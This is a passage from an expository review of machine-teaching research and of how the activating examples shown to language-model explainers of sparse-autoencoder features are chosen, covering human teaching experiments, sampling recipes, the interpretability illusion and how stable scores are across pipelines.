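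The scorer also makes errors. If it misjudges whether a text is financial, the program will treat a good description as a bad one and add examples that can only confuse the explainer. Running the scorer several times on each apparent mistake and ignoring those where its answers differ would help.

Most of the work is in testing, since every round runs the scorer over the whole pool. Dasgupta and colleagues prove that some work of this kind is unavoidable, because the learner's belief might match the target except for wrongly including one text that the teacher neither tested nor showed. They say the algorithm therefore suits machines better than people, who would have to take a quiz on the entire pool.

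They also describe a procedure for learners that can report uncertainty. The teacher goes through the pool in random order, asks the learner about each item, and reveals the label only if the learner's remaining hypotheses disagree about it. For cut-offs on a line, and for many other classes, the number of examples grows slowly with the size of the pool. An explainer could approximate this by writing several descriptions at once. The program would then label only the texts on which the descriptions lead to different predictions, although it would miss any mistake that all of them share.

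### Training a network to teach

The remaining option is to train a teacher on a simulated student. Milli and colleagues did this with neural networks, and their rectangle experiment showed how a teacher and student trained together can develop a private code. OpenAI's *Interpretable machine learning through teaching* (2018) calls this collusion, in which pictures of llamas and motorcycles might come to mean "dog".

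Milli and colleagues avoid this, as in the rectangle experiment, by training the student on random examples and then freezing it before they train the teacher. This corresponds to one round of the pedagogical equations, in which the learner assumes random examples and the teacher plans for that learner. The teacher can succeed only by using what the student learned from random examples, which is why its choices make sense to people.

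In one set of concepts, similar to the conjunctions discussed earlier, the examples are pictures that vary in size, colour, shape and border, and each concept fixes one to three of these properties. The obvious strategy with two positive examples is to vary every property the concept doesn't fix. To teach "red", the trained teacher shows a large red square without a border and then a small red circle with one. Its two examples shared only the required properties 87% of the time, compared with 36% for random examples and 0% for a teacher trained together with its student.

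In another experiment the concepts were groups in a family tree of animals, such as apes or parrots, and the teacher could show only photographs of the lowest groups. Teaching "ape" well means choosing two animals that share no smaller group, such as an orangutan and a siamang. The teacher trained on a frozen student always chose such pairs, while the teacher trained jointly with its student chose them at most 20% of the time, less often than random choice. Joint training did no better when the student had first learned from random examples.

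Milli and colleagues also tested the teacher's examples on people. In the picture task, 80 people saw two examples of each concept and then sorted new pictures. Those who saw the teacher's examples got 76% right, compared with 71% for random examples. In a harder task, 60 people had to learn that a category contained lines of two typical lengths. Those who saw the teacher's examples got 18% of the categories entirely right, compared with 8% for random examples. Both differences were statistically significant, but neither was large.

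The people had habits that the student network lacked and the teacher had not planned for. Many seemed to assume that a category of lines had a single typical length, so when they saw a short line and a long one, they concluded that medium ones belonged too. In the picture task, they paid too much attention to colour.

A team that trains a program to pick texts for one language-model explainer should expect the same problem if it shows those texts to people or to a different model. Zhu and colleagues suggest two ways to choose one set for several learners: minimise the risk for the learner with the highest risk, or minimise the average risk. For a feature, the first would mean showing each candidate set to a few different explainers and keeping the set whose worst description scores best. This multiplies the work of every evaluation by the number of explainers, and a set that suits all of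 them will usually be larger than the best set for any one.

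## Experiments on teaching people with chosen examples

A version-space learner gains most from two examples that lie as close to the boundary as possible, one on each side. Basu and Christensen (2013), in *Teaching Classification Boundaries to Humans*, tested such examples on people learning to sort computer drawings of mushrooms into safe and poisonous ones. In a pilot, 13 people scored 53.6% on a test after training on the mushrooms nearest the boundary, hardly better than guessing, and 71.7% after training on random ones. They also complained that the boundary examples were frustrating and confusing.

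The mushroom drawings in the pilot varied in three measurements, and the label depended on whether a weighted sum of those measurements was above zero. An SAE feature's rule has the same form but sums far more numbers. Two mushrooms with sums close to zero can look quite different, and nothing in either drawing shows how near the boundary it is. This is probably why mushrooms near the boundary taught people so little. The earlier recipe and football report, which fall on either side of a feature's threshold, have the same problem.

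### Easy examples before hard ones

Basu and Christensen's main experiment described each mushroom by four measurements, the width and height of its stem and cap. Of the 90 people who signed up, 54 finished. Each learned two different boundaries, one from random mushrooms and one with another teaching method. For each boundary, they trained on 30 mushrooms, guessing every answer before seeing it, and then classified 20 new ones without feedback. The training examples stayed on the screen throughout.

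The other methods combined three techniques. A coloured square showed how close each mushroom was to the boundary. An easy-to-hard rule excluded the mushrooms nearest the boundary at first and relaxed step by step until the 20th example. A *coverage model* used each person's right and wrong answers to estimate which kinds of mushroom they had mastered, and then favoured the other kinds.

| Method, compared with random examples | People | Change in test accuracy | p |
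|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty square only | 13 | −9 points | 0.12 |
| Coverage model only | 14 | −5 points | 0.43 |
| Difficulty square, easy to hard | 16 | +8 points | 0.08 |
| Difficulty square, easy to hard, coverage model | 11 | +12 points | 0.007 |

The full combination raised accuracy from 61% to 73%. People improved on test mushrooms at every distance from the boundary, so they learned more than just the clear cases. When the coverage model was used alone, it shifted towards hard examples, and people did much worse on the easiest test mushrooms, which suggests they had not grasped the concept at all.

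Eleven people is a small group, although the p-value of 0.007 would still be significant after correcting for the four comparisons. The result also doesn't show the effect of the easy-to-hard order alone, because every group that had it also saw the difficulty square. Basu and Christensen suspect that the square did harm and that the gains might have been larger without it.

### Why teachers start at the extremes

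People who teach a concept seem to avoid starting with examples near its boundary. In *How Do Humans Teach* (2011), Khan, Zhu and Mutlu asked 31 people to teach a robot which objects a person can pick up with one hand. Each participant first arranged photographs of objects along a ruler, from least to most graspable, and marked each one as graspable or not. They then held up photographs for the robot, one at a time, using as few as they thought necessary. The robot's gaze followed movement, but the robot did not learn from the examples.

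According to teaching theory, participants should show the two photographs on either side of their own dividing line, but nobody started with those. Twenty people began with the most graspable object, six with the least graspable and five with something else. About half then alternated between the two ends and worked inwards, most of the others went along the ruler from one end, and three showed only graspable objects. When the researchers asked why they had not started near the dividing line, most participants said they wanted to begin with clear examples.

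Khan and colleagues explain this choice by modelling a learner who attends to one property at a time and doesn't know which one matters. Every item has $d$ properties, each a number between 0 and 1, and the label is "yes" when the first property is at least 1/2. The learner picks a property and a cut-off at random from all those that fit the examples so far, and keeps them until an example contradicts them. The teacher shows one "yes" example with value $a$ on the first property and one "no" example with value $b$.

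Any cut-off between $b$ and $a$ on the first property still fits. But the two items also differ on the irrelevant properties, and any cut-off that falls between their values there fits as well. If $c$ is the total length of these irrelevant gaps, the learner's expected error is

$$R = \frac{(\tfrac{1}{2} - b)^2 + (a - \tfrac{1}{2})^2 + c}{2(a - b + c)}.$$

A cut-off on an irrelevant property gives the wrong label half the time. If $a$ and $b$ are both close to 1/2, hardly any cut-offs on the first property are left, so the learner almost certainly picks an irrelevant one. A wide gap between $a$ and $b$ makes the learner more likely to attend to the first property, though with a less exact cut-off.

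With ten properties and random values on the irrelevant ones, $c$ averages 3. The best pair is then at about 0.94 and 0.06, and leaves an error of 44%, only slightly below the 50% left by a pair right at the boundary. As the examples accumulate, fewer cut-offs on the irrelevant properties fit all of them, so $c$ shrinks and the best pair moves inwards. If $c$ takes its average value each time, the best second pair is at about 0.82 and 0.18, the third at 0.70 and 0.30, and the fifth at 0.55 and 0.45. In the study, the gap between the innermost "yes" and "no" also narrowed as people taught.

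If the first property is the only one, $c$ is zero and the best pair is at the boundary from the start. Khan and colleagues predicted this but did not test it. In slides for a later talk, *Capacity, Learning, Teaching*, Zhu (2013) compares their result with one from 32 people who taught a concept about lines, which have few noticeable properties besides length. Of these people, 56% used the boundary strategy, compared with none for graspable objects.

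The quantity $c$ also falls to zero when the "yes" and "no" examples agree on every irrelevant property. Khan and colleagues leave this case out because their teacher ignores those properties. By their formula, a teacher who can match the two examples this way should start at the boundary, however many irrelevant properties there are. Goldman and Kearns use such matched pairs in their teaching sets for conjunctions.

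### How limited memory changes the best set

A learner's memory can also make boundary examples a bad choice. Patil, Zhu and colleagues (2014), in *Optimal Teaching for Limited-Capacity Human Learners*, modelled someone who sorts a new item by comparing it with remembered examples. The items are lines of different lengths, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The support for "yes" is

$$S_{\text{yes}} = s_0 + \sum_{i \,:\, y_i = \text{yes}} e^{-k|x - x_i|},$$

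where $x$ is the new line, the $x_i$ are the remembered "yes" lines, $k$ sets how fast similarity fades with distance, and $s_0$ stands for irrelevant material in memory. $S_{\text{no}}$ is the same sum over the "no" lines. The learner answers "yes" with probability

$$\frac{S_{\text{yes}}^{\gamma}}{S_{\text{yes}}^{\gamma} + S_{\text{no}}^{\gamma}}.$$

The exponent $\gamma$ reflects how much the learner retrieves from memory before deciding. Patil and colleagues fitted the model to people's answers in an earlier experiment and got a $\gamma$ of about 4.8. They compared this learner with one whose $\gamma$ was ten times as high. If the support for "yes" is 10% greater than the support for "no", the first learner says "yes" 61% of the time and the second 99%.

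They then computed which 20 training lines would leave each learner with the lowest error. The true boundary was at 0.5. The labels in the test were partly random, so even a perfect rule would be wrong 21.6% of the time.

| Training set | Predicted error, limited memory | Predicted error, tenfold $\gamma$ |
|---|---|---|
| Two clumps far from the boundary | 24.5% | 21.6% |
| Lines spread evenly outwards from the boundary | 26.1% | 21.6% |
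| Two clumps next to the boundary | 39.7% | 21.6% |
| Random lines, with random errors in the labels | 33.2% | 26.2% |

The learner with the high $\gamma$ does equally well with any set that is symmetrical around the boundary. The limited learner does worst with the two clumps next to the boundary. The clumps are so close together that a new line resembles both almost equally, so the learner often retrieves the wrong one.

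Patil and colleagues trained 600 people online, each on one of the four kinds of set, and tested them on 60 lines spaced evenly over the whole range. People learned best from the set chosen for the limited learner, which was the two distant clumps. These people saw no lines near the boundary in training, but the test included many, so they must have worked out roughly where the boundary lay.

Comparing similarities led people to the right cut-off because length is a single scale and the boundary was halfway between the two clumps of lines. If the teacher had put one clump much closer to the boundary than the other, the same comparison would have led people to the wrong cut-off. Part of the chosen lines' advantage over random lines came from cleaner labels, since only the random set contained lines with the less likely label.

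Memory can't be the only reason that starting with easy examples helps. Basu and Christensen kept the earlier mushrooms on the screen, and people still gained from seeing the easy ones first.

### Giving teachers instructions

The people in Khan's study taught a robot much as they might have taught a person. *Eliciting good teaching from humans for machine learners* (Cakmak and Thomaz, 2014) reports four online experiments on whether instructions could make people choose examples that suit a machine. The learners were programs, so the results are about how well people teach, not what they learn.

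In the largest experiment, 160 people taught a simulated robot a category of cartoon face, such as "angry face". The faces had 8 or 16 two-valued features, and the category depended on two, four or eight of them. The robot kept track of the hypotheses consistent with its examples (its version space) and answered "Not sure" whenever they disagreed. Half the teachers got only the promise of a bonus for the best-trained robot. The other half got Goldman and Kearns's procedure for teaching conjunctions, written as a list of steps.

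Of the 80 teachers without instructions, 17 gave enough examples to identify the category, and only one did so with the smallest possible number. With instructions, 41 gave enough examples and 17 used the smallest number. By the time a perfect teacher would have finished, robots whose teachers had no instructions could classify 39% of all faces, compared with 82% for robots whose teachers had instructions.

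Even with the steps in front of them, many people made mistakes, mostly on the negative examples, each of which had to differ from an angry face in just one feature. They lost track of which features they had already changed or forgot to change one back. A program that chooses texts for an explainer wouldn't have this problem, but it would have to find or write texts that differ in only one property, which is much harder than changing an eyebrow with a click.

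In the second experiment, 40 people got looser advice, which was to make the angry faces as varied as possible and the other faces as close to angry as possible. They taught better than people given no instructions but worse than people given the steps. Several didn't know how many faces to show or when to stop.

The last two experiments had 40 people each and used a learner that gives a new item the label of the most similar example. In one, people taught it to recognise polar bears by choosing from 50 photographs. In the other, they taught it to recognise the Greek letter alpha by drawing examples with a mouse. In both experiments, the learners became accurate sooner when their teachers were advised to pick borderline examples. Teachers without this advice had caught up by the end in the polar bear experiment, but not in the letter experiment.

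Teachers can also misjudge which examples are close to the boundary, as they did with the photographs. The learner compared only colours, so the useful negatives were other animals in snow. Teachers with the advice picked more of these, but they also often picked a panda, which is close to a polar bear for a person but was not a borderline case for this learner. A program that chooses close negatives by text similarity could make the same mistake if the texts it chooses are not the ones that confuse the explainer.

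### What people pick when they can show only members

Most explainers see only texts on which a feature fires. Qiu, Leong and LaTourrette (2026), in *What Makes a Good Example?*, studied how people choose examples when they can likewise show only members of a category. They asked 24 adults to imagine teaching trainees to recognise alien species. The members of each species ranged from one creature to another through intermediate forms, and participants could pick one, two or three to show.

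With one pick, people chose the midpoint most often, in 26% of trials, and each end in 12.5%. Overall, these single picks were no closer to the midpoint than random ones would have been. With two picks, people most often chose the two ends, and with three, the two ends and the midpoint. Their picks were further apart than random ones, by 22.5% of the scale for two picks and 33.8% for three.

The study then compared these choices with four rules that a program could follow. Each rule used a pretrained image network to measure how similar two creatures are.

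- The *prototypicality* rule takes the creatures with the highest average similarity to the whole species.
- The *representativity* rule looks for a set $S$ in which every member of the species has a close match, by maximising $\sum_i \max_{j \in S} \text{sim}(i,j)$.
- The *diversity* rule makes the total distance between the chosen creatures as large as possible.
- The *combined* rule adds the representativity and diversity scores.

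With three picks, the prototypicality rule chose near-duplicates from the middle of the scale. The diversity rule picks both ends but doesn't favor the middle for its third pick, because on a straight scale the third point's distances to the two ends add up to the same total wherever it lies. With one of the two networks, it picked 0, 0.11 and 1.

The other network, a vision transformer, matched people better. When people picked two examples, the combined rule predicted how typical and how spread out their choices were with an average error of 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.12 for representativity, 0.18 for diversity and 0.43 for prototypicality. When they picked three, every rule except prototypicality had an error of about 0.04 or less.

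The two ends of a species mark its limits, as the corners do in Shafto and colleagues' rectangle game. Qiu and colleagues did not test any learners, so their results show what people believe makes a good set of examples, but not whether those sets help people learn.

### Predicting a classifier, mistakes included

A person explaining a feature has to say what the network responds to, which may not be the concept they expect. Yang, Vong and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching*, studied a similar task with an image classifier. Each participant saw a photograph and two categories, such as "barn" and "flagpole", and guessed which one the classifier had chosen. The 631 participants, in 15 conditions, each judged about 150 photographs without feedback. The classifier was wrong on two thirds of the photographs.

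Without explanations, people mostly assumed that the classifier would give the same answers they would. Yang and colleagues call this *belief projection*. The 76 people in the control group predicted 85% of the classifier's correct answers but only 33% of its mistakes, or 50% of its answers overall.

The other conditions added example images, maps of the parts of the photograph that influenced the classifier, or both. A program chose the examples by following the pedagogical model, with a second version of the classifier standing in for the person. It searched for two images from each category that would lead the stand-in to the classifier's answer, right or wrong.

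The 66 people who got chosen examples, maps and the real category names predicted 44% of the mistakes. They predicted fewer of the correct answers, 79%, and scored 55% overall. That is a reliable gain, but random guessing would score 50% on this test.

The maps did the most to help people notice mistakes. The chosen examples worked better than random ones when the classifier was right, especially for categories that people didn't know well, but the difference was not significant when the classifier was wrong. So people probably used the examples mainly to learn what the categories look like, and learned little about where the classifier gets them wrong. This may be partly because the stand-in shares most of its structure with the classifier, so images that lead the stand-in to a mistake may not lead a person to the same one.

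Explainers of features may project their beliefs too. An explainer who recognises Arabic script in the examples will probably assume that the feature fires on all of it, although Bricken and colleagues' Arabic feature doesn't fire on the prefix "al-". Additional typical examples won't correct this, so the teacher has to show a text that fits the expected concept but doesn't make the feature fire, or the reverse.

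Håvardstun, Ferri and colleagues (2023), in *XAI with Machine Teaching When Humans Are (Not) Informed*, also used teaching theory to explain a classifier. They trained a neural network on images of letters to compute a Boolean function, a rule built from "and", "or" and "not". The letters could vary in rotation and size. Their program picked images to teach people the rule, balancing how simple the examples were against how well people would then predict the network's output. They assumed that people favour rules with a short formula.

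Several studies varied whether participants knew which features of the images mattered. Participants identified the rule more often from the chosen images than from random ones. By Khan and colleagues' argument, telling people what to ignore should help, because it rules out wrong properties that they might otherwise mistake for the rule. An explainer prompt can include a little of this information, such as that the length of a text is irrelevant, but not much more, because the program usually doesn't know which other properties the feature ignores.

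### From lines and mushrooms to text

Boundary examples worked in these experiments when the learner was a program with a perfect memory, as in Cakmak and Thomaz's study. In theory, they are also a good choice when the learner already knows which property matters, or when the two examples are otherwise the same. They fail when people can't see what makes them borderline, as with the mushrooms, or confuse them in memory, as with the lines. Clear examples are then a better start, and the teacher can move towards the boundary later.

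This advice needs some adjustment for features. A clear "yes" and a clear "no" can teach a cut-off on a line because the learner can place the boundary between them, but texts don't lie on a line. Suppose an explainer sees the sentence about returning cash to shareholders as activating and the one about the choir as non-activating. "The word *return*", "any financial text" and "*return* in financial text" all fit, and the explainer can't choose among them by taking a midpoint. More clear examples of either kind wouldn't rule out any of the three.

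Matched pairs are fairly easy to build in text, because a writer can often change one phrase and leave the rest alone, as in the earlier questions about what the fund will return and what it will pay. That pair is close to the boundary but not confusing, because any reader can see the difference.

There is little evidence that this works with people. Ouyang and Frank's study of string rules is the closest case to text. Ten new people tried to guess the rule from each teacher's strings, and many succeeded with a handful of examples. But no comparison group saw random strings, so we can't tell how much the near misses helped. When the rule was at least three a's in a row, some learners thought any repeated letter would do. Showing them a string such as "bbb" marked as a non-match would have corrected them.

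Ouyang and Frank's learners had to state the rule, as an explainer does. The people who learned about mushrooms and lines only had to sort new items, which is closer to what a scorer does. Someone can sort mushrooms well above chance without being able to describe the boundary, and a description can be roughly right but too vague to sort by.

Patil and colleagues' result probably matters least for a language model that reads all its examples in one prompt, since it doesn't have to recall them later. It matters more for a person who reads a feature's dashboard, closes it and then tries to recognise the feature elsewhere.

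## Choosing the activating examples shown to an explainer

A feature may fire on thousands of texts, but an explainer's prompt has room for only a few dozen. Activating texts can show that a description is too narrow, but not that it is too broad. At best, a program can choose texts that cover the variety the feature fires on, without including so many odd ones that the explainer can't find the pattern. Most pipelines pick the strongest examples, a random sample of all activating examples, or equal numbers from each slice of the activation range.

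### Three recipes

Early pipelines favoured the strongest examples. In OpenAI's 2023 pipeline for GPT-2 neurons, Bills and colleagues gave GPT-4 each text as a list of tokens, one per line, with the activation after each token. EleutherAI replaced the list with running text, which is closer to how people read, and put marks around the tokens that activate the feature most. Displays for people still tend to show the strongest examples first. The display in *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) does this by default and draws a coloured line under each token to show its activation. It also has a histogram of how many texts fall into each range of activation, so readers can see how many activate the feature less than the examples shown.

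Strong examples suit a learner who needs clear cases to find out which property matters, like the learner in Khan and colleagues' model. But they are a poor choice for a learner who treats them as typical, because they come from one end of the activation range and may share properties that weaker examples lack.

A random sample contains each kind of activating text roughly in proportion to how common it is. Random sampling suits a Bayesian learner who applies the size principle, because that learner assumes the examples were drawn at random. Paulo and colleagues don't explain in their prompt how the texts were chosen, so the explainer must infer whether this assumption holds.

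Sampling from each slice of the activation distribution guarantees that both weak and strong examples appear. According to EleutherAI, Bricken and colleagues used 49 examples from different parts of the distribution. Paulo and colleagues tested a version with slices of equal size. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses a recent variant that sorts documents into slices by their highest activation and samples from every slice, including one for documents on which the feature is inactive. It cuts each document to a short snippet centred on the token with the highest activation, marks every token above 10% of the feature's maximum, and asks for a description of at most 20 words. This method suits a learner who can use activation strengths to tell the core of a concept from its fringe.

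*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* mixes a feature's strongest examples with examples taken from slices of its activation range. About half of the 30 examples usually come from the top quarter of that range. The paper uses separate sets of articles for writing descriptions and for testing them, with about 500,000 tokens in each set.

### What each recipe shows of one feature

Suppose the invented "return" feature fires on 1,000 texts in a collection. The 600 with the highest activations are about paying investors, and the next 300 are about savings. The last 100, barely above the threshold, are recipes and football reports. The explainer has room for 40 examples.

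| Recipe | Paying investors | Savings | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 40 strongest | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| 40 at random | 24 on average | 12 on average | 4 on average |
| Four from each tenth | 24 | 12 | 4 |

Given the 40 strongest examples, the explainer will probably write "*return* in text about paying investors". That description matches 600 of the 1,000 activating texts, a sensitivity of 60%. The other two recipes include the savings texts, which rule out that description.

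They also include four texts that don't belong. An explainer that worked as a version-space learner and considered only lists of requirements would have to drop both "return" and finance to fit these four, leaving something close to "any text". A more tolerant learner would treat them as noise. Paulo and colleagues' prompt tells the explainer that it need not mention uninformative examples, but a model may still stretch its description to cover them. Raising the threshold before sampling would remove such texts, along with some real ones.

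Random sampling and sampling by tenths give the same mixture on average because each tenth holds the same number of activating texts, but a random sample can miss a tenth by chance. A random sample of 40 misses the top tenth about 1.5% of the time, and a random sample of ten misses it 35% of the time. Sampling by tenths should therefore help most when the prompt has few examples. Bricken and colleagues instead used slices that each cover an equal range of activation for their human ratings. These give strong activations a larger share of the examples than random sampling does if strong activations are rarer than weak ones.

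### How the recipes compare

Paulo and colleagues compared the three recipes on more than 500 features, mostly using their standard set-up of 40 examples of 32 tokens each. The features came from an SAE with 131,000 features, trained on Google's Gemma 2 9B. They tested each description on 100 activating and 100 non-activating texts, taking ten of the activating texts from each tenth of the activation range.

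Besides fuzzing and detection, they used an *embedding* score. A small model turns the description and each text into vectors, and the score is the chance that a random activating text lies closer to the description than a random non-activating one. The table gives the median for each score. A description taken from a different, randomly chosen feature gets 0.51 on all three.

| Examples shown to the explainer | Fuzzing | Detection | Embedding |
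|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Random | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Equal numbers from each slice | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.68 |

Descriptions written from the strongest examples were better at rejecting non-activating texts (higher specificity) but missed more activating ones (lower sensitivity), especially those with weak activations. Descriptions from the other two recipes also did worse on weak activations, but the drop was smaller. Some of these descriptions were too broad.

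The differences between recipes are small compared with those between features. For random examples, the middle half of the detection scores ran from 0.62 to 0.84. With that spread, a median over 500 features has a sampling error of about 0.01. The gap of 0.03 to 0.04 in fuzzing between the strongest examples and the other two recipes is probably real, but the gap of 0.01 between random and sliced examples could be chance. The strongest examples have the best embedding scores, perhaps because a short, specific description is easier to match to a text.

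The test also favours the wider recipes, since its activating texts come from the whole range, as theirs do. EleutherAI had already remarked, about an earlier experiment on GPT-2 SAEs, that scores should rise when the explainer's examples resemble the test's. That experiment compared the top 10, 20 or 40 examples with samples from the top 200, samples from all activating examples, and a half-and-half mixture. The strongest examples again gave narrow descriptions. Paulo and colleagues note that a test using only the strongest activations, which was common practice, would miss this weakness of top examples.

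A user who cares mainly about strong activations may reasonably prefer the narrower description. The higher specificity of these descriptions is weaker evidence in their favor, because the non-activating texts were random and few of them would have misled a scorer.

Two features in Paulo and colleagues' appendix show how much the choice can matter in a single case.

| Feature | Recipe | What the description covers | Fuzzing | Detection |
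|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Buffer" | Strongest | Things that separate or protect | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| "Buffer" | Whole range | The same, plus "buff", "buffs" and "Buffy" | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Food | Strongest | Food, eating and leftovers | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Food | Whole range | Words near prepositions and articles | 0.57 | 0.54 |

For "buffer", the strongest examples made the feature look like an abstract concept, though it probably responds in part to the letters "buff". In the food case, the weaker examples hid a pattern that was clear in the strongest ones, and the explainer described the feature in terms of grammar instead. Its description did hardly better than one picked at random.

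Neither recipe is best for both features, so a pipeline could write one description from each and keep the better. Writing the second description would add little to the cost, since Paulo and colleagues put writing at $200 per million features, and their figures imply about $5,900 for detection scoring with 100 test texts per feature. The program should choose between the two descriptions on one set of texts and report the score on another, because the winner's score on the first set will tend to be too high.

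### How many examples to show

More examples helped Paulo and colleagues' explainer, up to a point.

| Examples shown | Fuzzing | Detection | Embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| 20 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| 40 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| 60 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.68 |

Going from 10 to 40 examples raised the scores about as much as switching from the strongest examples to a wider sample, but going from 40 to 60 changed them by no more than the likely sampling error.

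Teaching theory may explain the early gains but doesn't fully explain the plateau. In the earlier case of an irrelevant property that 95% of activating texts share, the chance that every example has it falls from 60% with ten random examples to 13% with 40 and 5% with 60. If coincidences like this caused most of the remaining errors, scores should still have risen a little after 40 examples. The remaining errors are probably of other kinds that more activating examples can't fix, such as descriptions that are too broad, features with no simple description, and mistakes by the scorer. Paulo and colleagues say only that the benefit seems to level off with the explainer they used.

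Other changes to the prompt mattered even less. Listing the activation strengths raised median fuzzing from 0.75 to 0.76 and detection from 0.73 to 0.74, which suggests that the explainer makes little use of them. Asking the model to reason step by step left fuzzing unchanged and slightly lowered the other two scores. Using texts somewhat longer or shorter than 32 tokens made no clear difference, although Paulo and colleagues expect features that depend on long stretches of text to be explained poorly at any of these lengths.

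Replacing the 70-billion-parameter explainer with an 8-billion-parameter one lowered the fuzzing score from 0.76 to 0.70, a larger drop than any of these changes caused. Using a model larger than the 70-billion-parameter one didn't help much. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5 scored 0.75 on both fuzzing and detection, and human explainers, who described only 100 features, scored 0.75 and 0.74. Since such different explainers reached similar scores, what the examples can convey, or the scorer, may limit the scores more than the explainer does.

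### When all the examples come from one collection

However a program samples, it can show only texts in its collection. In an archive of financial news, for example, every text containing "return" may be about finance. The descriptions "the word *return*" and "*return* in financial text" then make the same predictions on the whole archive, so no choice of examples from it can separate them, even if the program can also show non-activating texts.

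In 2021, Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues found that the sentences that most strongly activate a neuron in BERT, an early Google language model, can be misleading when they come from a single dataset. People looked at a neuron's top sentences in one dataset and named the pattern they shared, but the same neuron often showed a different pattern in another dataset. *Interpretability in Activation Space Analysis of Transformers* (2023) reports that Bolukbasi and colleagues found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across four datasets. They called this an illusion, because a neuron that seems to stand for one simple concept may respond to something much more complicated.

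"An Interpretability Illusion for BERT" gives two reasons why a neuron's strongest sentences can suggest different patterns in different datasets. Ordinary datasets cover only narrow slices of the sentences that English allows. Sentences from different datasets also sit in different regions of BERT's activation space, and a simple classifier could tell with high accuracy which dataset a sentence came from. The strongest sentences in one region share whatever is typical of that region, which may not be what activates the neuron elsewhere. The illusion also occurred with weighted combinations of neurons, so it may also affect SAE features, which are directions of this kind.

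Later descriptions sometimes overstate the finding. *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization* (2023) describes the concepts found in different datasets as entirely unrelated. But the average was 2.5 patterns over four datasets, which suggests that some neurons kept the same pattern in more than one dataset.

SAE features can produce the same illusion. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, July 2026) described the same features separately on four collections: the Pile (mixed text on which the SAEs were trained), C4 (cleaned web text), Wikipedia, and code from GitHub. One feature in Apertus-8B, a Swiss multilingual model, was described as titles and headings on the Pile, passive constructions with "by" on Wikipedia, and comments in assembly language on GitHub.

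A description can score well despite this problem if the test texts come from the same collection as its examples. For another Apertus feature, different collections led to descriptions as varied as headings, physical properties of objects, statements of who said or believed something, and assembly code. On a test of how well a scorer can use a description to predict how strongly the feature fires, these descriptions scored between 0.68 and 0.82 on their own collections, where 1 is perfect. A scorer applying the Wikipedia description to GitHub might do far worse, but van der Ben and colleagues don't report that test.

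Sometimes the collections show different parts of one concept. A feature in Pythia-160M, a small research model, seemed to be about bacteria and infections on the Pile and about computer viruses on GitHub. An explainer shown examples from both might have described it as viruses in general. Mixing collections in the prompt is an easy way to get more varied activating examples, and it removes coincidences specific to one source.

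Paulo and colleagues found that the text collection the examples come from makes little difference on average: the median detection score was 0.74 with examples from a large web collection and 0.76 with examples from the Pile. But the collection affects which features a pipeline can describe. The share of features that never fired fell from 15% on the web text to 1% on the Pile, which is closer to the SAE's training data. Descriptions of individual features can change a good deal even when the average stays steady.

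### How much the score depends on the pipeline

Van der Ben and colleagues wanted to know whether a feature's score reflects the feature or the way someone tested it. Their explainer saw the ten strongest 32-token texts from a collection of 10,000. They then varied one thing at a time, with a target of about 250 features in each experiment:

- the collection, using the four above
- the draw of examples, using five random sets of ten from the 100 strongest texts
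- the explainer, either Google's Gemini Flash or OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini
- the wording, using the original description and three paraphrases of it
- the design of the SAE, using three types

For all but the SAE design, they measured stability with the *intraclass correlation*:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

Here $\sigma^2_{\text{between}}$ is the variance in scores across features, and $\sigma^2_{\text{within}}$ is the variance in one feature's score across pipelines. An ICC near 1 means that each feature's score stays nearly the same when the pipeline changes, while an ICC near 0 means that the score carries almost no stable information about the feature. Estimates can fall slightly below 0. The table gives the results for detection and for *simulation*, in which the score is the correlation between the activations the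 scorer predicts and the real ones.

| What changed | Detection, Pythia | Detection, Apertus | Simulation, Pythia | Simulation, Apertus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collection | 0.15 | 0.41 | 0.03 | 0.16 |
| Draw of examples | 0.18 | 0.07 | −0.02 | −0.05 |
| Explainer | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| Wording | 0.82 | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.93 |

The texts mattered far more than the choice between two explainers or the wording of the description. Fuzzing was the exception, with an ICC below 0.3 even when only the wording changed.

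Van der Ben and colleagues also divided the variance in scores among the five things they varied. On Pythia, the collection and the draw together accounted for 88% of the variance in simulation scores and 80% in detection scores, while the SAE design accounted for 2% and 1%. On Apertus, the SAE design accounted for 15% for detection and at most 3% for the other scores. These figures come from the paper's appendix, and some differ slightly from those in the main text. The five shares add up to about 100%, so they leave out the stable differences between features, which the ICC takes into account.

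The result is a strong reason for caution when comparing two SAEs using scores from different papers. It is weaker evidence about how to choose examples for an explainer, because changing the draw changed both the texts the explainer saw and the texts used for scoring. For one Pythia feature, all five draws gave nearly identical descriptions (algebraic equations and variable assignments), but the simulation scores ranged from −0.18 to 0.73. Van der Ben and colleagues conclude that the noise in that case came from the scoring texts, not from the descriptions.

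Part of the instability also seems to come from a shift shared by all features. The average simulation score in the five draws was 0.21, 0.27, 0.52, 0.08 and −0.12 for the Pythia features and 0.15, 0.21, 0.46, 0.09 and −0.13 for the Apertus features. If each feature had received its own independent sample, averages over more than 150 features would hardly move, and the averages for two unrelated models would not rise and fall together. Each draw may have picked the same ranks in the same order for every feature, although van der Ben and colleagues don't discuss this. A shared shift lowers the ICC without changing which features score best. It can't explain all of the instability, because the ten highest-scoring features in one draw overlapped with those in another about as much as chance would produce.

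The small tests have a similar effect. Detection used ten activating and ten non-activating texts, so one text judged differently moves the score by 0.05, the typical difference between features in the draw experiment. Ranking features with a test this short would be hard even with a careful pipeline. Paulo and colleagues used ten times as many texts per feature and compared medians over hundreds of features, so their comparison of recipes is less affected by this noise.

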